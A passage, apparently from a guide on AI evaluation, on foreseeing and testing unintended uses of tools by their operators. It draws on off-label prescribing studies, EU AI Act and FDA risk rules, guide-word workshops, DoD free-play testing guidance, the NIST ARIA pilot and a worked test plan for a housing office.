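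People outside drug companies often thought of the new uses. Researchers traced the origins of 143 new drug therapies by asking the people who wrote the first important articles about each one whether the idea was theirs. Practising clinicians had made 82 of the discoveries (57%) in their own practice, independently of any company or university research. Company or university researchers had made or taken part in the rest, so drug companies were involved in at most 43%.

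A company also couldn't count on hearing about such a discovery. In a follow-up study, *Market Failure in the Diffusion of Clinician Developed Innovations*, von Hippel and DeMonaco found that doctors who discover a new use typically do little to spread the word, although their efforts help when they make them. They gain little from other doctors adopting the idea. A company therefore has to learn of new uses from journal articles, its contacts with doctors or prescribing data.

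There is no single figure for how long this takes, but careful counts have been slow. The American estimate came out five years after the prescriptions it describes. The Canadian results appeared in November 2015, almost six years after the last of the prescriptions and nearly eleven after the first, which was too late to help a patient harmed in 2005.

Once a company knows of a new use for its drug, it can run trials and apply for approval, which costs money and may fail, or it can do nothing and keep selling the drug. Radley and his co-authors called for more extensive surveillance of drugs already on the market, according to Dartmouth Medicine, to identify unapproved prescribing that lacks evidence. They also wanted to separate "clinically reasonable" off-label use from the kind that should cause concern, and cited the black triangle that British regulators use to mark new drugs and warn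 doctors to be careful.

### Recording the reason for each use

Both studies were possible only because records stated what each prescription was for. If a doctor prescribed an anticonvulsant to one patient for epilepsy, its approved use, and to another for headaches, a pharmacy's sales records would list the same drug and dose for both. Even with a million such entries, nobody could tell how many were off-label.

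To count off-label uses, researchers need a record of each use and the reason for it, and a list of approved reasons to check it against. To measure harm, they also need to know what happened to the patient. According to Syrop (2015), in *Association Between Off-Label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in Adults*, the Quebec study was the first to measure harm from off-label use with electronic records of both reasons and outcomes. The study recommended designing future health records to capture both.

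Doctors may not be able to say accurately how often they prescribe off-label, because they often don't know which uses are approved. American Medical News (2009) reported a national survey in which doctors correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given condition only about half the time, no better than guessing. The doctors in Quebec only had to enter the patient's condition, which the researchers later compared with the approved uses.

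An evaluator in the housing office can divide the work in the same way. The evaluator can ask the first clerk why she wants the assistant to rank repair requests, and someone else can check her answer against the list of tested uses. She can easily explain her reason, but she may not know whether the ranking is allowed if she hasn't read the policy. Her reason also affects how much the use matters. She may want the ranking for a monthly report or to decide whose boiler gets repaired first, and she could paste the same text into the assistant in both cases.

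Recorded reasons also have weaknesses. A doctor may choose an approved diagnosis because it comes first in a menu, or because the insurer pays only for approved uses, which makes off-label use look rarer than it is. Entering the reason is also invisible work, though it may not take long. If each entry took ten seconds, a figure assumed here for illustration, the 151,305 prescriptions in Quebec would have taken doctors about 420 hours over five years.

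Having users pick from a short list of reasons saves time but can hide the use that matters. A farmer who was wearing out his differential could truthfully have answered "farm purposes." A free-text box avoids this problem, but somebody has to read and sort the answers.

### Failed and forgotten uses

A sceptic could object that people mostly remember the new uses that succeeded. People may have tried many others and abandoned them, and they must have used some technologies only as planned. Anyone who reasons from the famous cases will then overestimate how often users change a technology's purpose and how well the change turns out.

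The telephone is limited as evidence of how often users change an invention's purpose. Historians wrote about sociable calls because they became a large part of what the telephone is for, and the case doesn't show how many inventions never gained a new use. The farm car's history is more mixed. Most of the conversion kits were sold for only a short time, some historians blame technical problems for their disappearance, and farmers eventually gave up the practice. Kline and Pinch were able to find these failures because they read farm papers and advertisements from the period, whose writers did not yet know whether the practice would last.

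The same objection applies to the survey of where new drug therapies came from. The survey was based on published articles, and a doctor who tried a drug for a new condition, saw no benefit and stopped had little reason to publish. So the 57% describes the origins of new uses that reached the literature and does not measure how many of doctors' ideas were good.

Prescription counts are much less exposed to the bias toward successful uses. Radley and colleagues chose some drugs because doctors used them most and others at random, then counted uses whether or not anyone would later call them discoveries. A slight bias may remain, because a drug with many off-label uses sells more and is more likely to be among the top 100. But nearly three-quarters of the off-label prescriptions had little or no scientific support, so success can't explain the result. If the famous cases mislead, they mainly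 make unplanned use look more beneficial than it usually is.

Evaluators have particular reason to look for uses that people tried and abandoned, because these are easily forgotten. A farmer who ruined his car's differential in his first week of using it to power a saw probably didn't try again, and he may not have written to the newspaper about it. Anyone who surveyed the farm later would have found him using the car as its maker intended.

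## Which unintended uses can be foreseen before a test?

Farmers were already running saws and grinders from stationary engines when they bought their first cars, so a carmaker who knew farms could have guessed that someone would try to run them from a car. Soon after Apple released the AirTag, a small tracker for finding lost belongings, in 2021, people used it for stalking and car theft. Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo (2023) call these uses predictable in *Approaching Unanticipated Consequences*. Calling a use predictable afterwards is much easier than writing it down beforehand, but European law will soon require some makers of AI systems to try to identify such uses in advance.

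### Foreseeable misuse in EU law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, ties many of its requirements to a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's online *Article 3* page defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including where and how people are meant to use the system. The provider is usually the maker. Its instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements all count as evidence of the purpose, so a claim in a brochure can widen it.

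Reasonably foreseeable misuse departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or from interaction with other systems. Despite the word "misuse", the definition requires neither bad intent nor harm. The housing clerk who has the assistant rank repair requests falls under it if the maker could have expected her to try. Her colleague's calls to tenants do not, because she makes them without the system. (The Act also uses "operator" for the businesses that make, import, distribute or deploy a system, so neither clerk is an operator in the legal sense.)

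For high-risk systems, the Act requires a continuous risk-management process. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives its four steps, in which the provider has to:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
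3. evaluate other risks that show up in data from after the system goes on sale;
4. adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

Foreseeable misuse appears only in the second step. Read literally, the fourth step requires providers to act only on the risks of intended use. But a later paragraph requires them to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all four steps, as far as technically feasible. A provider who has found a dangerous unintended use would therefore be unwise to rely on the narrower reading. The testing rules are also narrow, requiring tests to show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, with measures and thresholds suited to that purpose. A provider could arguably satisfy these rules without testing any foreseeable misuse.

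According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The draft also covers general-purpose systems, whose intended purpose is hard to define. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the banned use. For example, if a company sells an assistant for "all your office work" with a brochure that shows a manager ranking job applicants, then by the draft's reasoning ranking applicants is an intended purpose, even if the terms of service ban it. The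 rule makes vague descriptions risky for providers, but it also gives them a reason to write long lists of exclusions, which operators may never read.

### Use-related risk analysis for medical devices

Medical regulators expect a more detailed document called a use-related risk analysis. FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft guidance for drugs and for products that combine a drug with a device, explains how to prepare one. The company lists every task involved in using the product, including reading and understanding the label. For each task, it writes down the errors people could reasonably make and the harm that could follow from making them once or repeatedly. It then identifies the critical tasks, describes the measures that reduce the risk, and says how it will check that those measures work. It should start early and update the analysis for as long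 as the product exists.

*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two FDA staff members, includes a table for medical devices with columns for the task, the possible error, the harm, its severity and the method of checking the safeguards. The table has no column for a change of purpose or user, and this omission matters even for a simple device. FDA's 2016 guidance breaks the use of a blood glucose meter into seven tasks, from inserting a test strip to deciding what to do about the reading. If a patient's sister borrows the meter to find out whether she has diabetes, she may complete all seven correctly, and an analyst who looks for an error in each task would miss the unintended use.

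The FDA tells companies to evaluate foreseeable misuse "to the extent possible", including use by unintended but foreseeable users. An analyst who follows this advice has to add the sister as a separate row. The EU definition makes such cases easier to notice because it starts from the purpose, but Article 9 gives no method for finding them, so the two approaches work better together.

The FDA recommends ranking use errors mainly by how severe the harm could be, because their probability is very difficult to determine. This advice is also useful for AI, since the probability of a use that nobody has tried yet is very hard to determine too.

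Fiala and Maiorana describe three categories of submission under FDA's May 2026 guidance, and only the highest includes the full analysis. In their example of the lowest, a company changes the detection algorithm in software that finds lesions in the gut but leaves the screen, users, training and instructions as they were, so it sends only a conclusion and a short summary. This is reasonable for errors in using the screen. But a more accurate algorithm may also lead doctors to leave decisions to the software that they used to make themselves, even if the screen stays the same.

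### Moving each task to someone else

A function allocation helps an evaluator look for changes in the work around a tool as well as in how people use it. For example, a hypothetical hospital tool records a consultation and drafts a summary for the patient's record. Its maker tested it in a quiet room with adult outpatients who each spoke English with one doctor.

The evaluator first watches some clinics and lists every task, including those missing from the job descriptions, noting who does each one and who is responsible for it. The evaluator then imagines each task passing to another person, to the tool or to nobody, and asks why that might happen and what would follow.

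| Task | Done by | Responsible | What could happen if it changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the summary | Tool | Doctor | During an outage, a junior doctor who has never written one has to do it |
| Check the summary | Doctor | Doctor | A secretary who was not in the room checks it, or nobody does |
| Decide on follow-up | Doctor | Doctor | The doctor asks the tool what to do next |
| Write to the patient | Secretary | Doctor | The secretary sends the summary instead of a letter |
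| Choose billing codes | Coding clerk | Finance office | The tool suggests codes from the summary |
| Telephone patients with test results | Nurse | Nurse | The doctor, who now has more time, makes the calls |

The last row shows an extra task for the doctor. An evaluator who listed only the tasks that involve the tool would miss it, because neither the nurse nor the doctor needs the tool to make a phone call.

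There are six tasks and six possible holders: doctor, nurse, secretary, coding clerk, tool and nobody. Changing the holder of one task gives 6 × 5 = 30 possibilities, which a small group could discuss in an afternoon. Changing the holders of two tasks at once gives 15 × 5 × 5 = 375, too many to discuss one by one. Some of these paired changes matter more than either change alone. For example, if the tool chooses the billing codes and nobody checks the summary, a mistake in the summary ends up in the bill. The group can start with pairs in which one task used to catch mistakes in the other.

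*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a more formal method. Analysts draw a diagram of who does what, mark each point where the person and the AI exchange information, and consider how each exchange could fail. They then trace the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram. One question in the analysis is whether the person intends to use the output as the designer intended.

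Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. In the example, controllers who can't understand a recommendation either start ignoring the AI or accept its advice anyway. These are disuse and misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. No controller in the example gives the AI a different job. The method's question about intentions could lead an analyst to such a job, but the analyst would still have to think of it. Larwood and colleagues do not test whether their method finds more problems than other methods do.

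### Guide words

Guide words can help evaluators think of unintended uses. The technique comes from the chemical industry, where engineers go through a plant's design section by section and combine short guide words with quantities such as pressure and flow. For each combination, such as "more pressure" or "reverse flow", they look for a possible cause and its effects. An evaluator can do the same with the tasks, users and conditions in a tool's intended use.

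Four guide words are enough for a first pass: more, other than, by someone else, and under other conditions. The evaluator keeps a use only if somebody would have a plausible reason for it. The consultation tool yields at least these ten:

| Guide word | Possible use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More | Record a whole ward round and split it up by patient | One recording is less trouble than twenty |
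| More | Record telephone calls and conversations in the corridor | Doctors make decisions there too |
| Other than | Draft sick notes and referral letters | The summary already contains most of the facts |
| Other than | Suggest a diagnosis | The doctor wants a second opinion |
| Other than | Compare how well doctors explain risks | A manager needs material for appraisals |
| By someone else | A physiotherapist summarises treatment sessions | Her department has no tool of its own |
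| By someone else | A patient follows the summary as instructions at home | It is shorter than the leaflet |
| Under other conditions | Summarise a consultation held through an interpreter | Many patients need one |
| Under other conditions | Summarise a child's appointment, with a parent answering | The children's clinic uses the same rooms |
| Under other conditions | Dictate the consultation from memory afterwards | The doctor forgot to start the recording |

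These uses need different tests. With an interpreter in the room, the tool may record the same statement twice or attribute the interpreter's words to the patient. The evaluator can find these errors by comparing the summary with the recording as usual. That comparison would not show whether a patient can use the summary at home, because "Continue current dose" may be accurate and still be useless to someone who has forgotten the dose. When a doctor dictates from memory, the summary looks the same as any other, but there is no recording of the consultation to compare it with.

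Guide words make it less likely that an evaluator will overlook a whole kind of change. But "other than" covers every task except the intended one, so someone who knows the clinic has to think of the tasks doctors might want done.

### Interviews and workshops

Future users often know what other work they would do with any time a tool saves them. FDA recommends watching people use a similar product in their normal workplace and asking why they use it as they do. For the consultation tool, this could mean watching doctors who already use dictation software. FDA also suggests looking at complaint files and talking to training and sales staff, who may have heard about odd uses long before the designers did.

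Asking doctors how they might misuse the tool is unlikely to reveal much, because few people think of their own plans as misuse, and doctors may not know what the maker tested. An interviewer will probably learn more by asking which jobs they never get round to, which they would gladly hand over, and what they have tried with other AI tools. Individual interviews suit the last question best. FDA notes that people may find some matters easier to discuss individually than in a group, and a doctor who has pasted patients' notes into a public chatbot may not want to admit it in front of a manager.

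Groups make it easier for people to build on one another's ideas. In 2022, Darby and colleagues held three two-hour workshops, two with staff of a large telecoms company and one with academics and postgraduates. Participants used prompts such as analogies and counterfactuals to explore the consequences of a technology. The company's staff focused on what a particular technology could do in their workplace, while the academics considered a whole class of technologies and its effects. An evaluator who wants both perspectives should probably invite both workplace staff and academics.

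*Speculation for RE*, a later paper by Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo on the same workshops, also discusses the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and suggests why. An evaluator can easily adapt this to unintended uses by asking the group to imagine that a year has passed and half of the tool's use is for something nobody planned, then asking what it is.

Analogies with older tools can help start the discussion. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews recommends having participants offer several analogies and noting how each differs from the new case. Doctors who think of the consultation tool as a dictation machine may foresee using it after the patient has left, while those who think of it as a search engine are more likely to foresee asking it about treatment.

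### Uses generated by language models

Many developers never list intended uses. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) cites research on 32,000 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with models on the Hugging Face website. Only 17% to 23% of the cards had the sections on intended uses and on risks and limitations filled in. Herdel and colleagues therefore built a tool that uses GPT-4, now several generations old, to suggest uses and classify their risks.

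They tried the tool on facial recognition and analysis. Without guidance, a language model tends to return the best-known uses, so they gave GPT-4 a list of 46 areas to cover, such as education. GPT-4 described each use by its area, purpose, technical capability, "AI user" and the person affected. It also labelled each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and the tool discarded the unlikely ones. The tool then used a second prompt to classify the rest under the EU AI Act as prohibited, high-risk, or limited or low risk.

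The list covered 96% of the uses that Herdel and colleagues found in a review of the literature. About 12% of the generated uses had no match in a search of three million papers, including identifying illegal loggers and checking the identities of asylum seekers. The researchers also ran nine studies with 25 practitioners. Compliance experts judged 94.5% of the tool's legal classifications correct. Developers, who did not see the classifications, thought most of the uses only slightly risky for society, although the tool had classed more than half as high-risk or prohibited. A developer working alone might therefore have thought of these uses and dismissed them.

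The 96% is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because GPT-4's training data probably included much of that literature, and somebody had already foreseen any use described in a published paper. The 94.5% is about legal labels and has no bearing on whether anyone will adopt the uses. The practitioners rated the uses as somewhat to very likely to be adopted, but those ratings are also forecasts.

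Another weakness of ExploreGen is that its description of a use has no place for the operator. Its "AI user" is whoever deploys and manages the system, such as a school, rather than the teacher who works with it. ExploreGen is more likely to generate a use in which a school tracks attendance than one in which a teacher uses the attendance camera to see who is falling asleep. Evaluators could add the operator to the description, along with that person's reason for the use.

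*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar generator into the software that developers use to write prompts. In one example, a developer building an English-to-French translator sees a warning symbol that opens a sidebar with related news articles and generated uses and harms. The developer can then explore these and the people affected. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying potential harms on their own after using Farsight. The study did not measure whether the harms they identified later occurred.

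Newer models would probably produce longer and more plausible lists than either tool did in 2024. But longer lists take longer to review, and how plausible an item sounds does not reliably predict what a busy clinic will do.

### Today's work and tomorrow's tool

All these methods rely on ideas about a tool that its future operators have not yet used. The main difficulty, which David Woods and Sidney Dekker identified in *Anticipating the Effects of Technological Change* (2000), is that people imagine the new tool in today's work, but the tool will change that work. They argued that familiar shortcuts, including task analysis and design guidelines, had come to oversimplify the problem, and they called for ways to collect evidence about how people perform with systems that nobody has built yet.

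Doctors in the invented hospital write short notes because typing takes time. If an interviewer asks these doctors about the new tool, they will probably say that it will save them typing. But once a summary takes no effort to produce, the records may grow until nobody has time to read them, and doctors may start asking the tool to summarise its earlier summaries. The tool could then repeat a mistake from one consultation in every later summary. Summarising summaries is not among the ten uses in the table, and a doctor whose patients have short records has little reason to think of it.

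Andrews cites a case in which patient deaths rose significantly after a computerised system for doctors' orders was introduced. The system was meant to reduce medical errors but did not perform as expected in practice.

Evaluators can partly correct for this by doing the analysis twice. In the second round, the group assumes that the most likely uses from the first have become routine, rewrites the function allocation and applies the guide words again. For example, if every conversation now produces a summary, the group can use the guide word "more" to identify the problem of reading them all. But each further round is less reliable. Assuming for illustration that a group is right about each step half the time, a chain of three steps has a one-in-eight chance of being right.

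FDA's 2016 guidance recommends that companies run simulated-use tests in addition to analysis. Analyses involve no actual users, and use errors often surprise the analysts, so testing can reveal errors that the companies had not recognised.

### Comparing predictions with actual use

The obvious way to judge these methods is to compare the uses they predict with those that operators later adopt. Neither Herdel and colleagues nor Darby and colleagues did this, and no known study has done it for an AI system. It is therefore unknown what share of unintended uses a guide-word session or a language model would predict.

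An evaluator can easily compare the predicted uses with the observed ones by setting the list aside before operators start and returning to it afterwards. Operators should not see the list, because it would suggest uses to them. The evaluator can then calculate the share of observed unintended uses that were on the list and the share of listed uses that occurred. If the list has ten uses and operators adopt eight, four of which were on it, the shares are 50% and 40%. The first matters more, because a use missing from the list may have gone untested, while a prediction that never comes true has usually taken only a few minutes of discussion. Someone also has to decide what counts as a match before seeing the results, since an entry like "helps with paperwork" would match almost anything.

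Before anyone uses the tool, two groups can roughly estimate how many unintended uses they have missed by listing uses separately and comparing their lists. If the first group lists *a* uses, the second lists *b*, and *m* uses appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab* / *m*. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With 12 uses on one list, 10 on the other and 6 on both, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The groups have found 16 different uses, so about four are missing. This assumes that the groups think independently and that every use is equally easy to think of. In practice, both groups imagine the tool in today's work, so they tend to find the same uses and miss the same ones, and the number missing is probably higher than four.

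## How must a test be arranged for unplanned uses to appear?

A list of predicted uses is only worth checking if operators in the test are free to do things that aren't on it, and in most tests they aren't. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) set out the usual steps for testing a military system. Testers identify the system's intended tasks, choose measurable outcomes for them, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points that let them infer performance across those conditions. Each later step depends on the list of tasks, so if ranking repair requests is missing from it, nobody designs a measure for that task and no clerk does it during the test.

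When a script supplies the task, evaluators cannot see a clerk choose a different one, however many times they repeat the test. A script also hides extra tasks. A clerk who finishes twenty test letters early might normally use the time to telephone tenants, but she can't do so here because the tenants are not part of the test.

Scripted tests show how people carry out the planned task. If clerks check every date in a draft against the tenancy file, an observer can time this otherwise unseen work during a scripted session.

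Using real operators does not guarantee that unplanned uses will appear. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), the US military's general policy on testing, calls for "actual operators performing end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment". These operators may do the job every day, but somebody else has decided what they will do in the test. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits together with its operators.

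### Three conditions for free play

The 2024 framework on human systems integration from CDAO, the Defense Department's AI office, covers unplanned uses under the heading of emergence. It recommends free play under three conditions: operators must be free to use the system in new ways, they must have enough time to invent those ways, and evaluators must observe them outside standard conditions.

For unplanned uses to appear, a test needs to be unscripted and to give operators their usual files, their usual colleagues and a goal they can reach in more than one way. A clerk cannot paste in forty repair requests if the test computer holds only letters. She will also stop experimenting if an evaluator answers her questions with "that's not what it's for".

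Operators need time to discover unplanned uses because one use often suggests the next. A clerk might notice in her first week that the assistant can sort letters by subject, but think of sorting repair requests with it only when a pile of them arrives two weeks later.

People have little reason to improvise under standard conditions. A clerk who uses an AI system to draft letters may never ask it to rank repairs while the repairs team is fully staffed, but she may well try it on the Monday after a storm, when forty roofs are leaking and half the team is off sick. An evaluator who visits in a quiet week would see her use it only for letters.

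CDAO also wants evaluators to use representative service members, rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews, when they judge the quality of training. This advice matters even more in free play, because a hand-picked crew knows the approved procedures and may take pride in following them, while one of the maker's engineers may find uses that would never occur to a clerk. Ordinary staff include people who skipped the manual, people who used a rival product in their last job and people who dislike computers, and each group may depart from the plan differently.

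The framework's other main advice is to link each person's actions to their survey answers and interview. Suppose five of ten clerks say they trust the assistant's rankings, and the logs show five clerks using rankings without opening the files. The office-wide totals don't show whether these are the same five people. If they are, the evaluator has probably found over-reliance. If they are different people, the clerks who skip the files don't trust the rankings, and an interviewer should find out why they use them anyway. Perhaps they want only a rough order for a monthly report.

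### The 2025 guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) repeats this advice almost unchanged. It tells testers to set aside resources for free play and follow up on any emergent behaviour. It also repeats CDAO's recommendation that evaluators require a function allocation as part of the case that a system is fit for use. It notes that CDAO found no ready-made way to measure emergence, so evaluators have to build their own.

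The guidebook treats the machine and its user as one system, and defines emergent behaviour as the unexpected aspects of their interaction. Testers should characterise such behaviour when it occurs and keep the data throughout development, because a long record can help people improve the system's design and the plan for its use. Emergent behaviour is expected to increase after a system enters service, and the guidebook calls for plans and money to monitor it there.

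Evaluators may predict an unintended use, such as clerks ranking repairs, so "unintended" does not mean the same as "unexpected". Porter and colleagues add that emergent behaviour can be desirable or undesirable. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether a use was intended, whether anyone predicted it and whether it did any good.

The guidebook advises against judging a team of people and machines by outcomes alone. Tests can cover only a small part of the possible situations, so testers also need to know whether the team made its decisions for valid reasons. This includes decisions made in new uses. If the assistant ranks the most dangerous boiler first because that tenant wrote the longest letter, the ranking is poor evidence that the assistant can judge danger. Measures of how well people and machines work together are still incomplete, according to the guidebook.

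One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the guidebook restates, gives less support to free play. It calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses, so a programme could satisfy it with scripted tests alone. Another principle, that systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, gives testers a better reason to look beyond the defined uses.

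The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers military systems that act physically and independently, and excludes business systems, decision aids that do not physically act, and the automation of tasks in systems that people operate. The housing assistant would fall outside its scope, and the warning system that helicopter crews repurposed to find targets probably would too. Even for the systems it covers, the guidebook says the department's measures of human-autonomy teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. The earlier guidance is therefore more useful for testing an assistant or a decision aid.

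### Field testing in the ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a civilian version of free play in the pilot of its ARIA programme, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and the pilot used three scenarios: learning about a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. NIST ran fixed sets of prompts, had red teamers try to make the applications break their rules, and had field testers use them as ordinary people might.

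Before each scenario in NIST (2025), the field testers had a "Free Play" session in which they used a chatbot to learn about any topic they liked. They then received a goal, such as planning a meal around their dietary restrictions, and exchanged messages until they felt they had the information they needed. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire.

This arrangement meets little of CDAO's first condition. Testers could choose the topic, but the instructions told them to use the chatbot to learn about something. They also had no job, colleagues or backlog, so no extra task could arise. This limits what we can learn from the pilot about unplanned uses, but it is hardly a failure by ARIA's own standard, since NIST designed field testing mainly to find out what content and functions people meet in regular use, and whom they help or harm.

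Fixed prompts and field testers gave different results on an item that scored whether an application had broken its rules, with 10 as the worst score. The meal planner scored 5.33 with the fixed prompts and 2.50 with field testers, while the trip planner scored 3.00 and 3.42, respectively. Part of the meal planner's gap may come from the prompts, since one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few people planning their own dinner would request.

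In the questionnaire, NIST asked field testers how likely they were to use the application again for the same task, but not what else they might do with it. NIST did ask red teamers about harmful outcomes outside the original scenario, and it could have put a similar question to the field testers with very little extra effort.

Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said that human testers can help reveal impacts "not known ahead of time", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The article adds that ARIA, NIST's evaluation programme, does not certify products. The programme has since moved beyond its pilot, with NIST publishing a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations on 18 September 2026. NIST also took comments until 6 October on TEVV-Athlon, a broader draft framework for evaluating AI (NIST, 2026).

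### A model test

The plan below applies the guidance to the housing office. All its details and figures are invented.

Before the assistant is installed, the evaluator writes the function allocation, seals the list of predicted uses and randomly selects clerks from those who will work with the system. The selected clerks get the same training as everyone else. During the test, a second person reviews everything that leaves the office, whether or not the assistant was involved. This protects tenants without singling out any use as suspicious.

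In the scripted runs, every clerk drafts replies to the same twenty letters, and the evaluator measures the time taken, the errors and how much checking the clerks do. Half the clerks do this before free play and half afterwards, because someone who has just spent two days drafting letters may see the assistant as a tool for letters only. If the clerks who began with the script find fewer new uses than the others, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the script narrowed their ideas.

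Free play then lasts several weeks. The evaluator tells the clerks only to handle their own cases as well as they can and to use the assistant if it helps, and suggests no uses. If a clerk asks whether she may try something, the evaluator tells her to do what she would do if nobody were testing, unless it is on a short list of prohibited acts, such as sending tenants' medical details outside the office. The weeks should include a quiet spell, a backlog and a morning when the assistant is down.

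The system logs each request, the answer, and whether the clerk copied, edited or discarded it. Telephone calls don't appear in this log, so clerks are also asked by message, at two random times a day, what they are doing and why. A code number links each clerk's log, message replies, survey answers and interview.

Coders divide the records into episodes, each a stretch of work with a single aim, and compare every episode with the function allocation:

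| What the clerk did | Function allocation | Departure | Use of the assistant | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted a reply about a parking permit | Clerk with assistant | None | Intended | A tenant asked |
| Ranked forty repair requests | Repairs team | Task moved to clerk and assistant | Unintended | The repairs team was short-staffed |
| Translated a tenant's letter | Outside translator | Task moved to assistant | Unintended | The translator takes three days |
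| Telephoned a tenant about late rent | Not listed | Task added | None | The letters were finished |
| Checked the dates in a draft | Not listed | Task added | Intended | An earlier draft had a wrong date |

Further columns record whether the use was on the sealed list, what happened to the result, and whether the clerk did the same thing again. The last column helps identify uses that people try once and drop.

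Two coders fill in the sheet without seeing each other's answers. Suppose that they code 200 episodes. Both mark a departure in 24 and no departure in 160. The first coder alone marks one in 10, and the second alone in 6. They agree on 184 episodes, or 92%, but most of that agreement comes from ordinary letters. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder had marked departures at random, at his or her own overall rate. The first coder marks 17% of episodes and the second 15%, so *p*ₑ is 0.17 × 0.15 + 0.83 × 0.85 = 0.731. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.731) / 0.269, or about 0.70. The coders agree far more often than chance would produce, but of the 40 episodes that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 24.

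The 16 disputed episodes deserve the closest reading, because new kinds of use fit poorly into an existing coding sheet. The coders should discuss them with a third person who knows the office, add a category if they need one, and then recode the earlier episodes.

Results from the ARIA pilot, in which seven annotators worked on 508 dialogues, suggest how much shared rules can affect their judgements. Calibration usually means that annotators practise on shared examples until they apply a question in the same way. Of the clear yes-or-no answers about whether an application had broken its rules, NIST counted 29% as "yes" in the uncalibrated judgements (185 of 630) and 18% in the calibrated ones (49 of 267). The two sets of judgements may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole gap.

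At the end comes a debriefing with each clerk. "Did you use the assistant for anything you weren't supposed to?" is a bad question, because it asks for a confession. These work better:

- What do you do now that you didn't do before the assistant came?
- What did you try that turned out to be useless?
- What would you show a new colleague that isn't in the training?
- Has anyone else stopped doing something because you do it now?
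- If the assistant disappeared tomorrow, which jobs would be hardest to keep up?

The interviewer should not be the clerk's manager, and the office should promise the clerk beforehand that her answers will not affect her appraisal. It must also tell her what it could not keep confidential, such as a serious risk to a tenant. The interviewer brings out the log only after the open questions, then goes through a few episodes with her. Any uses she left out at first give a rough idea of how much an interview alone would have missed.

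### Cost, comparison and the effect of being watched

Free play adds a lot of work, mostly in coding, since the clerks are doing their normal jobs. If it produces 3,000 episodes and each takes two minutes to code, two coders need a total of 200 hours. The evaluator can save time by having the first coder read everything and the second read every episode the first marked, mixed with a random fifth of the rest. If the first marks 450 episodes, the second reads 450 + 510 = 960, and the total falls to 132 hours. The evaluator then has to allow for the uneven sampling when calculating kappa.

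Designers can also reduce the cost of logging. Porter and colleagues recommend building data recording into a system from the start, so that testers can collect evidence from exercises and real missions as well as from formal tests. Even so, several weeks of free play would be hard to justify for a tool that suggests names for meeting rooms. They would be much easier to justify where a plausible new use could injure someone or make them lose their home.

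Two systems are also hard to compare after free play, because their operators will have done different things with them. Counting new uses does not help much. If operators find twelve new uses for one assistant and three for another, the first may be riskier, or it may just be more useful. Fixed scenarios do not always allow comparison either. NIST warns that its published pilot scores for three applications cannot be meaningfully compared, because each application had a different task.

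The scripted runs provide the comparison, and free play can improve them by revealing uses that nobody would otherwise have known to test. Once clerks have started ranking repairs, the evaluator can write a test in which both assistants rank the same forty requests and a surveyor judges the results. That test is as repeatable as any other.

The objection about observation is harder to answer, because clerks who know that someone is logging their work may avoid anything that looks improper. Others may invent uses to please the evaluator, particularly if they have heard that the test is meant to find unplanned uses. Secret logging would avoid both problems, but it would seriously breach the clerks' trust and be illegal in many places.

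An evaluator can at least look for these effects. If observers sit in the office on randomly chosen days, the evaluator can compare the logs from those days with the logs from the others. If unintended uses make up 4% of episodes on observed days and 9% on the others, visible observers seem to discourage such uses, and the figure may be higher still without any logging. Uses invented to please the evaluator should fade after the first couple of weeks, and clerks will often leave the results unused.

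Because of these distortions, free play is much better at showing that a use can occur than at showing how often it will. If a clerk ranks repairs for three weeks and acts on the results, the office knows that this can happen, even if the logging affected her behavior. If the log shows nobody doing this, the office learns much less, because a clerk who thinks the ranking would get her into trouble can paste the requests into a chatbot on her own phone, which the log won't record.

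## How many operators and how much time does a test need?

If three clerks use the assistant for a month and none of them uses it to rank repair requests, that use may still be common among the other two hundred clerks. An evaluator can draw a conclusion from the absence of a use in free play only if enough operators had the chance to show it.

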